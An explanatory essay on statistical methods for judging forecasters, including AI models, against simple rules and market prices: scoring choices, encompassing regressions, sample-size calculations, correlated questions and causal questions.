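With w = 9, a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance should report 50%. Pratt and colleagues gave equal total weight to the events that happened and the events that didn't, in a set where about a quarter happened. That amounts to w = 3, so a forecaster who believed 25% should also have reported 50%. Scoring only the upheavals makes w infinite, so the best report is always 100%.

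Grouping by outcome can also make a good forecaster look biased. Of the 20 governments that the corrected analyst gave a 40% chance of falling, exactly 40% fell. But the ten governments that fell had been given an average chance of only 32.5%, which looks like a serious underestimate. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping cases by forecast and then checking the outcomes. A noon temperature of 10°C was probably higher than forecast in Oslo in January and lower than forecast in Dallas in July, but neither miss means that the forecaster was biased.

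A writer who knows the outcome can also distort the evidence a test supplies. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, gave seven language models increasingly detailed briefings on 40 resolved questions from Manifold. The models' average probability for the actual outcome rose from 52% to 69% when the AI that wrote the briefings knew the answers, but only to 57% when it didn't. The informed writer had instructions not to state the outcome, and an audit found explicit hints in fewer than 2% of cases. The informed writer may have chosen evidence that pointed to the actual outcome, though the other writer may just have had less decisive evidence.

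### Comparisons that work

Analysts can still focus on the difficult cases if they select them using information available beforehand. They could look only at minority governments, countries with an election due, or questions where the rule gives a probability between 20% and 80%. Dominus grouped ForecastBench's market questions by price in this way.

If the analyst's 20 shaky governments were, for example, all the minority governments, anyone could have identified them in advance. In this group, the no-change rule scores 0.40, the alarmist 0.49 and a 40% forecast 0.24. Scoring only this group makes the no-change rule look worse without rewarding the alarmist, because the 12 governments that survived still count. The analyst's 40% is now just the group's base rate, so to show more knowledge, a forecaster would have to say which minority governments will fall. Analysts should fix the groups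 before they see the scores, because almost any forecaster will lead in some group if there are enough possible groupings.

For death tolls, Lerch and colleagues recommend a version of the CRPS that adds up the squared errors only for thresholds in the range of interest, such as 1,000 deaths or more. Every month still counts, so a forecaster who expects a massacre every month is penalized for each false alarm. In their simulation, this kind of score ranked the three forecasts correctly, giving 0.018 to the well-informed one, 0.019 to one that knew only the long-run distribution and 0.575 to the exaggerated one. But tests using such scores were generally no better at detecting real differences than tests using ordinary ones.

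The basic way to compare a forecaster with a rule is to subtract one score from the other on each question, average the differences and divide by the standard error. Economists call this a Diebold–Mariano test, and they increase the standard error when forecasts cover overlapping periods. Pairing scores by question matters because some questions are hard for everyone. In Jenkins and Cardei's main test, differences between questions accounted for 85% of the variation in scores, and differences between models for 0.5%.

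Subtracting the rule's score from each forecaster's score shows who did better or worse than the rule. It can't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, because the same amount is subtracted from every score. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) confirms this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. So when the rule is the crowd price, the forecaster that copies the price most closely can still rank first on a leaderboard that measures improvement over the price.

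### Does the forecast add information?

A forecaster can score worse than a rule and still know something that the rule leaves out. A regression can test for this by using both forecasts to explain the outcomes:

log-odds of Yes = a + b × log-odds(rule) + c × log-odds(forecaster)

If c is positive, combining the forecaster with the rule would beat the rule alone, while a c of zero means the forecaster adds nothing. The regression also corrects for exaggeration, so it would detect the knowledge of the analyst who said 70% and 16%, even though that analyst's score only tied with the no-change rule. Economists call this kind of regression a forecast encompassing test. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) uses a close variant and finds that standard benchmark forecasts of US recessions add nothing to its own.

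*AIA Forecaster* gives an example that uses the market price instead of a simple rule. On heavily traded markets, Bridgewater's system scored worse than the price (0.126 to 0.111, where lower is better). But the best mixture of the two gave the system a weight of one third and scored 0.106 on questions left out of the fitting, so the system had useful information that traders had missed or underweighted. On ForecastBench's 76 market questions, the system's weight was 87%, but with a wide 95% interval of 42% to 100%.

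Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, measured how much adding a forecast to the price improves on the price alone. It reported the gain in nats, or natural-log units. A gain of 0.09 nats raises the probability given to the actual outcome by about 9% in relative terms. Across rounds from July 2024 to May 2026, ForecastBench's own set of language models added about 0.001 nats, and newer models added no more than older ones. The superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in the one round they joined.

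The contrast probably overstates the human advantage in insight. If Vaticinus used the freeze value as its price, the superforecasters had up to ten more days of news than the price reflected, and models without search could not read that news. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' lead over the models was also wide, from 0.004 to 0.177 nats on the 56 questions they answered. The models in ForecastBench's own set run on simple prompts. Systems from outside teams, many of which do research, added 0.004 nats on average, but almost nothing without their best round.

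The regression is also too unstable to rank individual forecasters. When Vaticinus split each round's questions in half and estimated c on both halves, the two rankings correlated at only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score. The method is better suited to large groups of forecasts.

Replacing the price with a base rate would test for knowledge beyond the rule instead of beyond the crowd, which is a much lower standard. A positive c would still not show whether the knowledge came from a news search or from an understanding of the people involved.

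### How many questions it takes

Suppose that a forecaster is truly better than a rule by 0.01 on the Brier score, and that the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. With n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15/√n. For a 95% interval around an observed difference of 0.01 to exclude zero,

1.96 × 0.15/√n < 0.01, so n > (1.96 × 15)² ≈ 864

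That is about 900 questions. But even then the test would succeed only about half the time, because luck pushes the observed difference below 0.01 as often as above it. For an 80% chance of success, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96:

n = (2.8 × 15)² ≈ 1,764

or about 1,800 questions. Without pairing, the test would need far more. If each forecaster's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the two answer different questions, each needs about 6,300.

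Many well-known comparisons use far fewer questions. The 95% interval would extend about 0.05 either side of the result with the 31 questions in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, and about 0.04 with the fifty or so in the Metaculus Cup. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* criticises *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* for its limited statistical power.

These calculations assume that questions are independent, but political questions often depend on the same event. If questions come in groups of m, and score differences within a group have a correlation of r, the required number of questions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 20 questions about each election and a correlation of 0.2, this factor is 4.8, which raises the requirement from 1,800 questions to about 8,600.

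Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can exploit questions whose answers depend on the same event. Suppose that two candidates have equal chances, and that 100 policy questions each have an 80% chance of Yes if one wins and 20% if the other does. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler assumes that the first candidate will win and says 80%. If the guess is right, the gambler scores about 0.16, and the lead will look highly significant in a test that treats the questions as independent. If it is wrong, the score is about 0.52. The gambler does worse on average but has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster, and among many entrants the top places will tend to go to gamblers who guessed right. Testing over several periods helps, as long as different events decide the answers in each one.

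### Conditional and causal questions

Simple rules are less useful for questions of the form "If A happens, will B follow?", because few past cases meet the condition and those that do may be atypical. These questions can also be scored only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, a test that needs 1,800 results must start with about 18,000 questions.

A historical frequency can answer a conditional question correctly and still mislead someone who has to make a decision. Suppose that peacekeepers mostly go to the wars that are hardest to end:

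| Type of war | Peacekeepers sent: share that resumed | None sent: share that resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to end | 44 of 80 (55%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Easy to end | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All | 46 of 100 (46%) | 31 of 100 (31%) |

A forecaster who knows only that peacekeepers will go in should put the probability that the war will resume at 46%. In these figures, peacekeepers reduce the risk in both kinds of war, but a minister who compared 46% with 31% would conclude that they increase it. The minister's question is causal, and answering it requires some idea of why governments send peacekeepers. That is much closer to understanding political actors than quoting a frequency is. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* accordingly offers separate tools for conditions that might come about and for choices that the user controls.

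According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Its researchers expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The models tested are now old, and the researchers were working on a new benchmark.

Nobody can rerun history to score a causal forecast, so the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play the game forward many times to see that decision's effect. This gives causal questions definite answers, though in a world with fixed and published rules.

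An AI's explanation of its forecast is a poor substitute for such tests. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) warns that an answer to an open-ended "what if" question can sound plausible even when it drifts from the premise, skips steps or reverses cause and effect. It proposes assessing the causal steps as well as the final answer.

Base rates also help less when the subject is changing fast. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did. People who reasoned from a theory of how AI improves with scale did better at forecasting AI than those who started from history, the reverse of the usual pattern. But the misses are closely related, so they may amount to one large error rather than dozens of separate ones.

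### How much is left to predict

A small lead over a simple rule is more impressive when a large lead was not possible. Suppose a base rate scores 0.21 and no forecaster, however well informed, could expect to score below 0.18. A forecaster who scores 0.185 has a skill score of only 0.12 but has made five sixths of the possible improvement. If a perfect analyst could reach 0.05, the same forecaster has made less than a sixth of it.

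Daniel Reeves argues that the limit is close. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, in which prediction markets had only 3% less error than simple statistical models on sport and 6% less on cinema takings. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018) similarly finds that, in forecasts of company earnings, decades of data on individual analysts improved accuracy by only a few percentage points beyond the gain from correcting each analyst's consistent bias.

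Astral Codex Ten replies that sport is a misleading guide, because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep matches close. Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection and separately analyzed American football games between strong and weak teams. The markets' typical error was 13.0 points, compared with 13.5 for a model that used past wins and losses and 15.1 for one that ignored the teams' records. So even in lopsided games, most of the achievable improvement came from knowing each team's past wins and losses.

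The better argument for a higher limit comes from geopolitical questions. Markets beat a constant 50% forecast by about 0.04 on sport, whereas Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions. Part of that gap comes from the low share of questions that resolve Yes. If the share is 30%, a constant forecast at the base rate beats 50% by 0.04, and the professionals beat the base rate by about 0.09. That lead is still about twice the figure for sport, but it doesn't show how much better anyone could do.

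Astral Codex Ten puts the chance of AI far surpassing top humans at about 70%. It makes rough estimates of the possible gain by comparing it with earlier advances, such as chess programs' lead over grandmasters. By these estimates, on questions that a market prices at 50%, the best possible AI would assign an average probability of 54% to 62% to the events that do happen. If the AI is well calibrated, that lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to between 0.23 and 0.19. These numbers depend heavily on the choice of comparison, and the post calls them napkin maths.

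De Neufville also thinks that AI systems are well short of their limit, because some of their faults look easy to fix. For instance, they can't open some web pages that people can read, and they sometimes misapply probability. Several superforecasters quoted by Good Judgment see a more persistent weakness on geopolitical questions with little data, where context matters most. Giving an AI access to those web pages would raise its scores without improving its judgment of what a president will do next.
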